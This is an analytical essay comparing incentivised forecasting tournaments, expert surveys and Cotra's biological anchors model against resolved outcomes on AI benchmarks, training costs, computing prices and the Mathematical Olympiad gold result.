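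A direct test of whether deliberation in the XPT improved accuracy would compare the private first forecasts and final forecasts of participants who stayed to the end, on questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 summary of the resolved questions compares groups of people, not stages of the tournament. It reports that the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but an organiser can take a median without any discussion. Karger drew on how little people changed their forecasts when planning a later study of nuclear risk, for which the institute surveyed experts instead of asking them to debate online for four months.

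### Five people and one outdated article

One XPT question asked for the lowest price of enough processing power to do a billion calculations a second by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that some participants started from old data and unknowingly predicted future prices higher than those already available. The question linked to an outdated Wikipedia article, and many forecasters used no other source.

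This mistake should have been easy to catch, since the organisers had promised to pay for the 2024 answer and anyone could have looked up current prices. Someone on at least one team did catch it. That team wrote in its rationale that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data and concluded that its forecast was faulty for every date, but it left the numbers unchanged.

The rationale summarized the team's discussion, and its writer could not correct other members' forecasts. Those members would have had to return to the question, read the comment and revise their answers, at a time when replies were slow and many experts were leaving. Another team also complained in its rationale of erroneous inputs, and of having few forecasters, who gave few arguments.

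Taking the team's median could not fix the problem either. If the five faulty prices were all higher than the three sound ones, both middle values of the eight were faulty. A median limits the effect of a few people's separate mistakes, but most of the team had made the same one. Anyone who saw the numbers without the source may even have taken the five similar answers as confirmation.

The error matters for AI timelines because the price of computing is an input to Cotra's model. If that price is too high, the model gives too late a date for when the computation for transformative AI becomes affordable. Hadshar's colleagues made their indirect estimate by putting superforecasters' answers into the model, and that estimate may therefore be too late for a reason unrelated to judgement about AI.

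### Reasons that a reader can check

Some forecasters argue that rationales are more useful than the probabilities they support. In the case of the outdated prices, someone who saw only the team's median would not have known anything was wrong, while someone who read the rationale would have learned not to trust the median and why. Discussing the Good Judgment Project, which did not study the quality of people's explanations, Karger argues that a policymaker will find it hard to act on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online, and easier to act on an analyst's account of what drives the outcome.

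Written rationales also help readers update a forecast before its outcome is known. Some XPT teams expected a shortage of training data to limit the size of language models. If developers get round the shortage, readers will know which part of the forecast to revise without waiting until 2060. This only works for reasons that somebody can check, unlike one of the XPT's rationales for later dates, the possibility that we live in a simulation in which nobody can build AGI.

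But a forecast that is easy to check can still be wrong, and forecasts can be accurate without explanations, as they were in the football prediction markets, where traders did not have to explain their bets. The jam experiment also suggests that the reasons people write down may not be the ones that produced their forecast. If so, refuting those reasons would not change the forecast.

XPT rationales have another weakness, because each one summarised the arguments of people who disagreed. The median date was not derived from those arguments, and possibly no one on the team believed all of them. Unlike a critic of Cotra's model, a reader who rejects a rationale's argument about training data cannot tell whether the superforecasters' 2060 should become 2055 or 2040.

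Organisers could check how a forecaster's reasons affect her date by asking how the date would change if a particular reason turned out to be false. The 22 people in the later project answered similar questions about AI risk. For instance, the sceptics said they would raise their probability from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

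## How incentivised forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Since 2021, several organisers have offered people money to forecast AI progress on questions that have now resolved. Most of these questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems on which developers report their systems' scores. A high benchmark score falls far short of AGI, but comparing the forecasts with the actual scores shows how well paid forecasters have predicted AI progress.

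### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind in August 2021. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score any system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH requires a system to produce its own answers to competition maths problems. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams, from high-school to professional level. The third benchmark tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video, and the fourth tests whether it can classify images altered to fool it.

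Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years. With 60 to 70 participants, that came to about $20 per person for each forecast.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. In August 2021 the best MATH score was 6.9%, and Steinhardt was amazed that the crowd expected 52% by 2025. A system scored almost 52% three years early. Its developers published the score on 30 June 2022, the cutoff date for that year's forecast, so a one-day delay would have made the forecast look much better.

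Better-paid forecasters with strong records made a similar mistake. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety about $2,500, at a high hourly rate, to forecast MATH scores for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's distribution. Low pay might still help explain the Hypermind forecasts, since $20 does not buy much research. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could submit, a limit Samotsvety did not have.

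The error was also widespread. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one participant reports coming 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that such a jump had a precedent, since scores on LAMBADA, another language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Researchers had also tried few systems on MATH by 2021, which was a good reason to give a wide range.

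The forecasts for June 2023 allow a rough comparison of paid and unpaid forecasters. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts on 17 July 2022 and compared them with the Metaculus community's from the same day. Hypermind's paid forecasting closed four weeks later. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside its range. Its median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that developers could reach about 74% just by combining two existing methods.

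Hypermind's paid forecasters did worst overall, even though they had an extra month of news and could read Steinhardt's published forecasts. Two benchmarks are too few to rank the sites, and Metaculus users may have known more about AI. One person who had forecast both on Hypermind and in the XPT thought Hypermind's traders were less informed, and suspected that its display of the current score drew ignorant forecasters towards low numbers. The same person had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did, so confidentiality can keep the best-informed people out of a contest however large the prize.

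Steinhardt also used the XPT to compare AI experts with superforecasters. Its participants had predicted scores for 2024 and 2030. The 2024 results were not yet known in August 2023, so he used Metaculus's latest forecasts in their place. The table shows the chance, according to Metaculus, that the 2024 score would exceed each group's 95th percentile. If a group's forecasts were good, this chance should be about 5%.

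| Benchmark | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

He concluded that the AI experts had done better than the superforecasters, though they were probably overconfident too. A year earlier, he had expected the typical machine-learning researcher to do worse than professional forecasters. He thought that experts who agree to register forecasts may be better than average, and that the XPT's experts had also made more effort. His earlier impression came from hallway conversations, whereas XPT participants gave numerical forecasts and were offered a small reward for accuracy. The difference gives some support to the tournament's methods, but he was comparing remarks he remembered with written forecasts that other people made after the surprise of 2022.

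Forecasting in several rounds improved the XPT's MATH forecasts. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above the score that a system had just achieved. They raised it considerably by the final round. At least one participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning against underestimating progress. A one-off survey would have recorded only their first forecast, although the improvement may have come from learning about the new score rather than from arguing with teammates.

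### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Cotra worked, commissioned a broader set of questions in 2019. Metaculus put 111 of them into a tournament with prize money. They covered benchmarks, computing power, research publications and the economy, with time horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023.

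He scored the site's combined forecast when each question closed. For questions about a quantity, such as a price, Metaculus's log score compares the forecast with an even spread of probability over the permitted range. A positive score means the forecast did better than the even spread. The average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions of this type. Around 30% of the forecasts did worse than an even spread.

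Even with prize money, these forecasts fell short of Metaculus's usual standard. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder, or may have attracted fewer or less careful forecasters. An earlier series, from late 2019 and early 2020, used a mix of Metaculus's top forecasters and AI safety experts, who had an average score of 1.766. This could mean the choice of forecasters matters more than prizes, but the earlier average covers only 11 different questions.

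Across all 69 questions, the forecasts were not clearly biased towards faster or slower progress, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of publications. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain the difference. Forecasts that were too high were often far too high, with the true value falling below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th percentile and the median.

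Some of these questions had little to do with AI's abilities. Prieto points out that the world's top supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and that some lack the graphics chips used for AI. Counts of new papers over six months depend heavily on conference deadlines. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) also criticises the tournament because nobody had tied its opening questions to a decision. Those questions, such as how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030 or what share of US GDP would come from software, might still add to a general picture of the field.

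Accuracy did not depend on how many people answered a question, but every question had at least 25 forecasters, and adding more may make little difference beyond that point. Accuracy also did not depend on how long after closing a question resolved, but most of the resolved questions looked no more than about two years ahead.

### The XPT's resolved questions

The XPT's near-term questions are the part of the tournament in which the organisers paid people directly for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the scores that AI systems went on to achieve:

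| Benchmark | What it tests | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Knowledge across many academic and professional subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. They gave an even lower probability to a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

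Together, the three benchmarks favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of roughly 3 to 1, assuming the illustrative correlation of 0.7 used earlier. The ratio for MATH alone is 21.4/9.3, or 2.3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all three benchmarks gives about 17 to 1, but that would be right only if the questions were independent. With a correlation of 0.7, the three count as 1.25 independent questions.

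The three misses do not by themselves prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster will see a result as surprising as the one on QuALITY about one time in five. Three such surprises would happen about one time in 125 if the scores were independent, but about one time in five if the scores always rose together.

These benchmarks are now historical measures. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. The XPT also asked for MATH and MMLU scores in 2030, but those questions will probably add little information because the scores have hardly any room left to rise.

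Over all 38 resolved questions, which also covered biological and nuclear weapons and climate technology, the XPT's most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and domain experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant's. That would put the typical member of the public at about the third percentile of the tournament. The organisers chose participants for their skill or knowledge, so the comparison cannot show how much of their lead came from payment or deliberation.

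Individual participants in the four-month tournament did worse than two simple rules, one predicting that a quantity will stay the same and the other extending its current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, though "no change" would have been a very poor forecast for the MATH benchmark. The median of the participants' forecasts did better than individuals did. There is weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

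### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

Some forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey, can already be checked. One question from late 2025 concerned the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

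A reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems. When the survey ran, the four leading systems had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the advance over what the earlier systems had solved together was smaller than the jump from 7% to 33% suggests. Luck could also have contributed, since a system that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question counts the best score by any system, which makes a lucky result more likely than it would be for a single system. But the panelists were forecasting that best score, so the question will still resolve at 33% or higher.

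In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a system completes successfully 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these medians:

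| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for December and was within half an hour of the other two medians. The forecasts could still prove roughly right if progress stalled after that. A few late respondents may have seen the new figure before answering.

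The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 would mean doubling about every three years. The Mythos preview had just doubled the record in a single update. The superforecasters' answers imply doubling about every 20 months.

Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of the XPT. They also expected AGI slightly earlier. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. If the 20% chance that it does not happen is included, AGI becomes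 more likely than not in the late 2050s on the experts' figures.

It is not clear how general the reversal is. In the late 2025 survey, experts still tended to predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed. LEAP's experts also include economists and policy researchers, so they are a different mix from the XPT's AI specialists. But LEAP's superforecasters do seem to have changed their minds more than its experts. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

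In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra writes that in mid-January she predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. By early March, her forecast already looked clearly too conservative. She had also predicted that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She at first decided that this prediction was wrong, but on review found the case more ambiguous.

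### How close AI is to the XPT's "advanced AI"

By early October 2026, no developer appears to have announced a system that meets all four of the XPT's criteria for advanced AI. Systems are much closer to meeting some criteria than others.

The criterion about answering questions across diverse fields is the easiest to consider met in substance. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, when Steinhardt treated 90% as roughly expert performance, and later systems are stronger.

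AI can probably also solve interview-level programming problems. A system that can solve a third of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, or complete most software tasks that take an expert three hours, should be able to solve typical interview questions. But Hadshar gives the criterion as high competency on the APPS benchmark, so someone has to run APPS and publish the score to resolve the forecast.

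The two-hour adversarial Turing test is harder to judge from other results. Benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, but a judge in this test looks for any sign that a contestant is a machine, including answers that are too good or too fast. Developers normally train their assistants to admit to being AI, so they would have to prepare a version that tries to pass as human. They would also need judges, human contestants and enough repetitions to show that the system passes reliably.

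Learning *Montezuma's Revenge* is the oddest of the four criteria. The same system must also meet the other three, so a specialised game-playing program would not count. A general model's training data probably includes guides to the game, so the question's judges might have to decide whether the model learned from playing or from the guides.

The AI experts' 90% interval for advanced AI begins in 2029, and the superforecasters' begins in 2035. If a developer ran all four tests and passed before 2029, the date would fall outside both intervals. If nobody runs all four, the question could stay open into the 2030s, and the superforecasters would appear more accurate than their understanding of AI justified.

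### Whether the misses have a common cause

The misses on language benchmarks overlap a great deal, because the Hypermind contest and the XPT both asked about MATH and MMLU. A forecaster who did not foresee GPT-4 would have been wrong in both, so counting each exercise as a separate failure exaggerates the evidence against forecasters.

Steinhardt's review of his own reasoning suggests that forecasters can underestimate the combined effect of several improvements when they judge each one separately and doubt each one. In 2022 he listed several improvements that might raise MATH scores over the following year and expected only some of them to arrive, but most did. He later estimated that a larger and better-trained model had added about 11 percentage points, and that training it on its own correct step-by-step solutions had added another 8.

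The way benchmark questions resolve may also contribute. They depend on the best score anyone reports, which cannot fall and which a single laboratory can raise, whereas the cost of a fuel or the capacity of an industry depends on many firms building physical plants.

The XPT's climate forecasts erred in the opposite direction:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
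|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The same tournament, with the same payments and rationales, produced forecasts that were too low for AI and too high for climate technology, which rules out a general tendency to underestimate technology. These results and the Metaculus forecasters' overestimates of computing power fit the idea that people underestimate records in software and overestimate the spread of physical equipment.

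A survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025 complicates this explanation. Its 421 respondents came mainly through the site's newsletter and social media, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
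| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their task was easier than the XPT's, because they were forecasting only a year ahead and had already seen earlier forecasts fail. Still, their record shows that people do not always underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. Nor did they overestimate every real-world measure, since their largest underestimate was of revenue. Epoch AI attributes the miss on Cybench partly to respondents who wrongly expected developers to avoid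 publishing high scores, for fear of drawing attention to their systems' hacking abilities.

The climate results may help explain why the AI experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. On hydrogen and carbon capture, the specialists again expected more progress than the superforecasters, but this time their forecasts were less accurate. People who work on a technology may tend to expect it to advance quickly, because they know its possibilities or because optimists are more likely to enter the field. If so, the AI experts' higher probabilities could come as much from that tendency as from better knowledge of language models.

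## Earlier estimates and tournament forecasts of the same quantities

Paid forecasters' misses on AI benchmarks do not show whether the earlier estimates would have done better. That comparison requires a forecast of the same quantity made outside a tournament. Cotra's biological anchors model provides the best cases, because the XPT's organisers could infer values for the model's inputs from the answers to several tournament questions.

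### The cost of training a system

One input is how much a developer will spend on computing for a single training run, in which an AI system learns from data. Cotra forecast in 2020 that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by 2025. The XPT superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. In August 2022, after technology companies' shares had fallen, Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 now seemed a little less likely.

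Hadshar reports that Cotra and the XPT forecasters estimated spending on training runs in different ways. Cotra started from what a company could afford. The richest AI developers held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and could borrow far more, so she thought one might spend $100 billion on a final training run by 2040 if it expected to build transformative AI. Many XPT forecasters instead applied a modest multiplier to the current cost. Their teams wrote that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for a few years, that major companies were cutting budgets, and that the recent growth could not last much longer.

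The superforecasters' figure was probably already too low when the tournament closed. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) cites estimates of $43 million to $50 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. The public did not know GPT-4's cost in October 2022, which partly excuses the participants. But they were forecasting the record for the end of 2024, and they made their forecast later than Cotra made hers and for an earlier date.

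The error has since grown. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. A summary of Epoch AI's findings from July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Developers disclose little about their newest systems, so one of them may have spent more.

Cotra's forecast was much closer than the XPT's. This comparison uses a logarithmic scale so that a forecast ten times too high and one ten times too low count as equally wrong, with an error of 1. Cotra's $1 billion was about twice the cost of Grok 4, an error of 0.3, or 0.4 after adjusting for inflation since 2020. The XPT's medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years, which gives about $38 million for 2025. This is 13 times too low, an error of 1.1.

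The figures for 2024 are less certain. Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training* charts costs from the 2025 AI Index Report, where the highest is $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023. That is more than five times the superforecasters' median, but the report uses cloud rental prices for computing, which tend to give higher totals than the cost of owning the hardware. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, may have cost around $400 million, and OpenAI probably spent much of that in 2024. The XPT question counted unreleased systems, so the true answer for 2024 could be closer to $400 million than to $192 million.

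The superforecasters' longer-range forecast was even less accurate. Doubling every 8.4 years from $35 million gives about $300 million in 2050, and xAI passed that figure 25 years early. According to Epoch AI, spending on large training runs has been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, $35 million becomes $490 million in three years.

Cotra was less accurate about the years before 2025. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-4 cost less than $80 million in 2022. However, Cotra was also counting unreleased systems, which she thought could cost two to eight times as much as published ones. In mid-2023, when the largest run had cost roughly $60 million, the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million looked far more sensible than her forecast of $1 billion.

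The spending question raises doubts about the tournament's methods. The organisers paid for accurate 2024 forecasts, and participants had months to discuss them. The experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. The experts' initial forecasts were closer to the truth than the superforecasters', and discussion made them less accurate.

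### The price of computing and the pace of better algorithms

Cotra's model also uses an estimate of how much computation a dollar will buy, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Her 2022 forecast for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The XPT superforecasters' median forecast for 2024, converted to the same units, was 7 × 10¹⁷.

By 2023 the best chips offered about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar at manufacturers' prices, so both forecasts were already too low. This value was also outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. Hadshar concluded that Cotra's forecast would necessarily be more accurate, because it was higher and the best available price was unlikely to get worse.

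The XPT question used a chip's retail price on release, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get, which she estimated cut the price by a factor of two to three. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the difference between the forecasts, but Cotra's figure was 5.4 times the XPT's, so on a logarithmic scale the discount accounts for 41% to 65% of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the outdated Wikipedia article that misled many participants.

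Cotra's forecast looks worse when compared with what developers actually pay. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $490 million, or 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That is about a quarter of Cotra's figure, or a third after adjusting for inflation, and one and a half times the XPT's. The $490 million covers more than chips. In Epoch AI's data on large training runs, about half the spending goes on other hardware and energy. But Cotra tried to include such costs, since she based her forecast on rental prices and allowed for chips running below full speed.

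Cotra appears to have underestimated the cost of training by a factor of three to four, while the superforecasters overestimated the price of chips, which is what they were asked to forecast, by a factor of about six. Their number is closer to the cost of training Grok 4 only because the two differences happen to cancel out. With only one training run as evidence, neither forecast is clearly more accurate.

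The superforecasters did better on algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed to reach the same performance. Cotra expected the requirement to halve every 2 to 3.5 years, and the XPT's medians for 2024 and 2030 imply a halving every 1.6 years. An Epoch analysis published in December 2022 put the historical halving time at 0.75 years. However, that analysis and the XPT question both concerned image recognition, and Cotra had lengthened her estimate because she expected slower gains on the broad abilities that transformative AI would need. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of her model.

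### What the inputs do to the date

With Cotra's own inputs, her model gives about a 46% chance that the computation for transformative AI will be affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' medians for spending, prices and algorithms, it gives about 20%. The optimistic end of the superforecasters' ranges raises this to 32%, and the pessimistic end lowers it to 7%.

The organisers published two different median dates for the version with XPT inputs. Hadshar's post on timelines gives about 2080, while her post on the model's inputs and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* both give about 2090. The later date fits the model's probabilities better. The model gives about 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and a straight line between those points is at 43% in 2080 and reaches 50% in 2088.

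Most of the difference between 46% and 20% comes from different expectations about how fast spending will grow and computing prices will fall, and spending accounts for more of it than prices. Cotra expected spending to double every 2.5 years after 2025, while the superforecasters expected it to double every 8.4 years. It is too early to judge forecasts of growth until 2100, but Epoch AI reports 2.4-fold annual growth, which means doubling in less than ten months.

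Epoch's Direct Approach model helps test how much these dates depend on Cotra's assumptions. It estimates the computation needed for transformative AI from scaling laws instead of comparisons with biology. With Epoch's default inputs, which extend past trends, its median date is 2036. Hadshar and her colleagues replaced some of these inputs with XPT forecasts and got 2065 from the superforecasters' figures and 2052 from the experts'. The superforecasters' figures again move the median later by decades, but the resulting date is more than 20 years earlier than the one they produce in Cotra's model.

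Cotra's better forecast of spending therefore does not show that her dates of 2050 and 2040 are right. Her model is very sensitive to the amount of computation that transformative AI would require, and the XPT had no question about that amount. An early date is compatible even with the superforecasters' inputs if the requirement is low enough, but if it is much higher than Cotra thought, her dates will be too early despite faster spending.

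### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the XPT's superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and its domain experts 8.6%.

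Two well-known AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had publicly forecast almost the same thing, with their reputations at stake but no money. They were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in sudden jumps. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave AI a more than 16% chance of being capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano settled on about 8%. Christiano restated both numbers in a February 2022 post.

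| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | −2.53 |
| XPT domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | 0.706 or better | −1.83 or better |

All four thought a gold medal unlikely, but the result favours Yudkowsky over the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of at least 7 to 1, and Christiano over them by about 3.5 to 1. The superforecasters also had more information, because the XPT closed eight months after Christiano's post and the surprising MATH result of June 2022 came in between.

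Christiano and the XPT's experts gave almost identical probabilities, although he worked without payment, a team or months of structured discussion. This suggests that subject knowledge, which he and the experts shared, mattered more than the tournament's methods. However, one person's forecast of one event cannot rule out that those methods helped.

The question's wording may have lowered the superforecasters' probability. The XPT question was when an AI would win a gold medal, and someone reading it strictly might doubt that the organisers of a contest for teenagers would ever award one to a machine. The challenge that Christiano and Yudkowsky were discussing also had a strict condition, which was that developers had to publish their system before the contest. Yudkowsky noticed this condition and said his figure referred to the technical capability. However, the experts in the XPT answered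 the same question as the superforecasters and gave nearly four times the probability.

### What surveyed researchers expected

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys also forecast when AI would be able to do particular tasks, some of which it can now do. The table gives the date by which the 2016 respondents thought there was a 50% chance that AI could do each task.

| Task | 50% date | What has happened |
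|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Language models could do this for many major languages by about 2023 |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | A company began driverless deliveries on a Texas route in 2025, but most trucks still need drivers |
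| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest | About 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper, when the best human score was 90 |

Unpaid researchers answering a short survey were right to within about three years on poker, translation and essays. Their forecast for the Putnam was about 25 years too late, and the superforecasters' forecast for the Olympiad was also too late. The researchers should have had an advantage because they worked on AI, but they answered six years before the XPT, when language models could barely write a coherent paragraph.

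These dates are weak evidence for comparing the accuracy of surveys and tournaments. No tournament collected forecasts for the same tasks at the same time, and deciding when AI has met each description takes judgment. A translator of a less common language might well say that AI has not met the second description. But the Putnam result shows that the older surveys' forecasts could also be much too cautious. Anyone who rejects the XPT because it underestimated mathematical ability has the same reason to distrust those surveys' dates for HLMI.

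### Unpaid forecasts of 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* tests how well people can forecast without a tournament. It offered high scorers a possible place on a leaderboard. Neither the survey page nor the announcement by the forum user Jonas_ mentions prize money, so respondents appear to have taken part for interest and reputation. Rationales were optional, and few people wrote them. Epoch AI found 33 rationales among 317 responses to the question about AI companies' revenue.

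Despite this, the survey's medians were close to the results on some benchmarks, and its respondents gave well-judged ranges. Respondents could choose to add an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The table shows how many of these intervals contained it.

| Question | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
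| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern about technology | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| AI companies' revenue | 57.7% |

Across the five benchmarks, the average is 81%, almost exactly what it should be. Only about a third of respondents gave intervals, though. Everyone answering a question was also forecasting the same result, so the average rests on only five outcomes despite the hundreds of intervals.

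The most impressive median came within a percentage point of the FrontierMath result partly by luck, because it pooled a group whose forecasts were generally too low with one whose forecasts were generally too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a reported score of 24%, when the previous record was 2%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) points out that o3 had already beaten the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement. Epoch AI puts that earlier median about 30 percentage points below the eventual result, and the median from people who answered afterwards about 10 points above it.

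Inaccurate background data was a problem in this survey, as it had been in the XPT. The survey listed 35% as the best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, because its organisers did not know that a US government institute had measured 45%. It also gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents used growth rates of up to threefold. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the newer figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is closer to the actual $30.4 billion than the median forecast of $16 billion but still far too low.

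Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the weapons forecast, where respondents doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expertise.

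The survey's participants were unusually interested in AI, and some had excellent records, including Cotra, who came third. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its three staff members who agreed to be named, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their colleague Eli Lifland, who decided how to resolve and score the questions, stayed off the named leaderboard. People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

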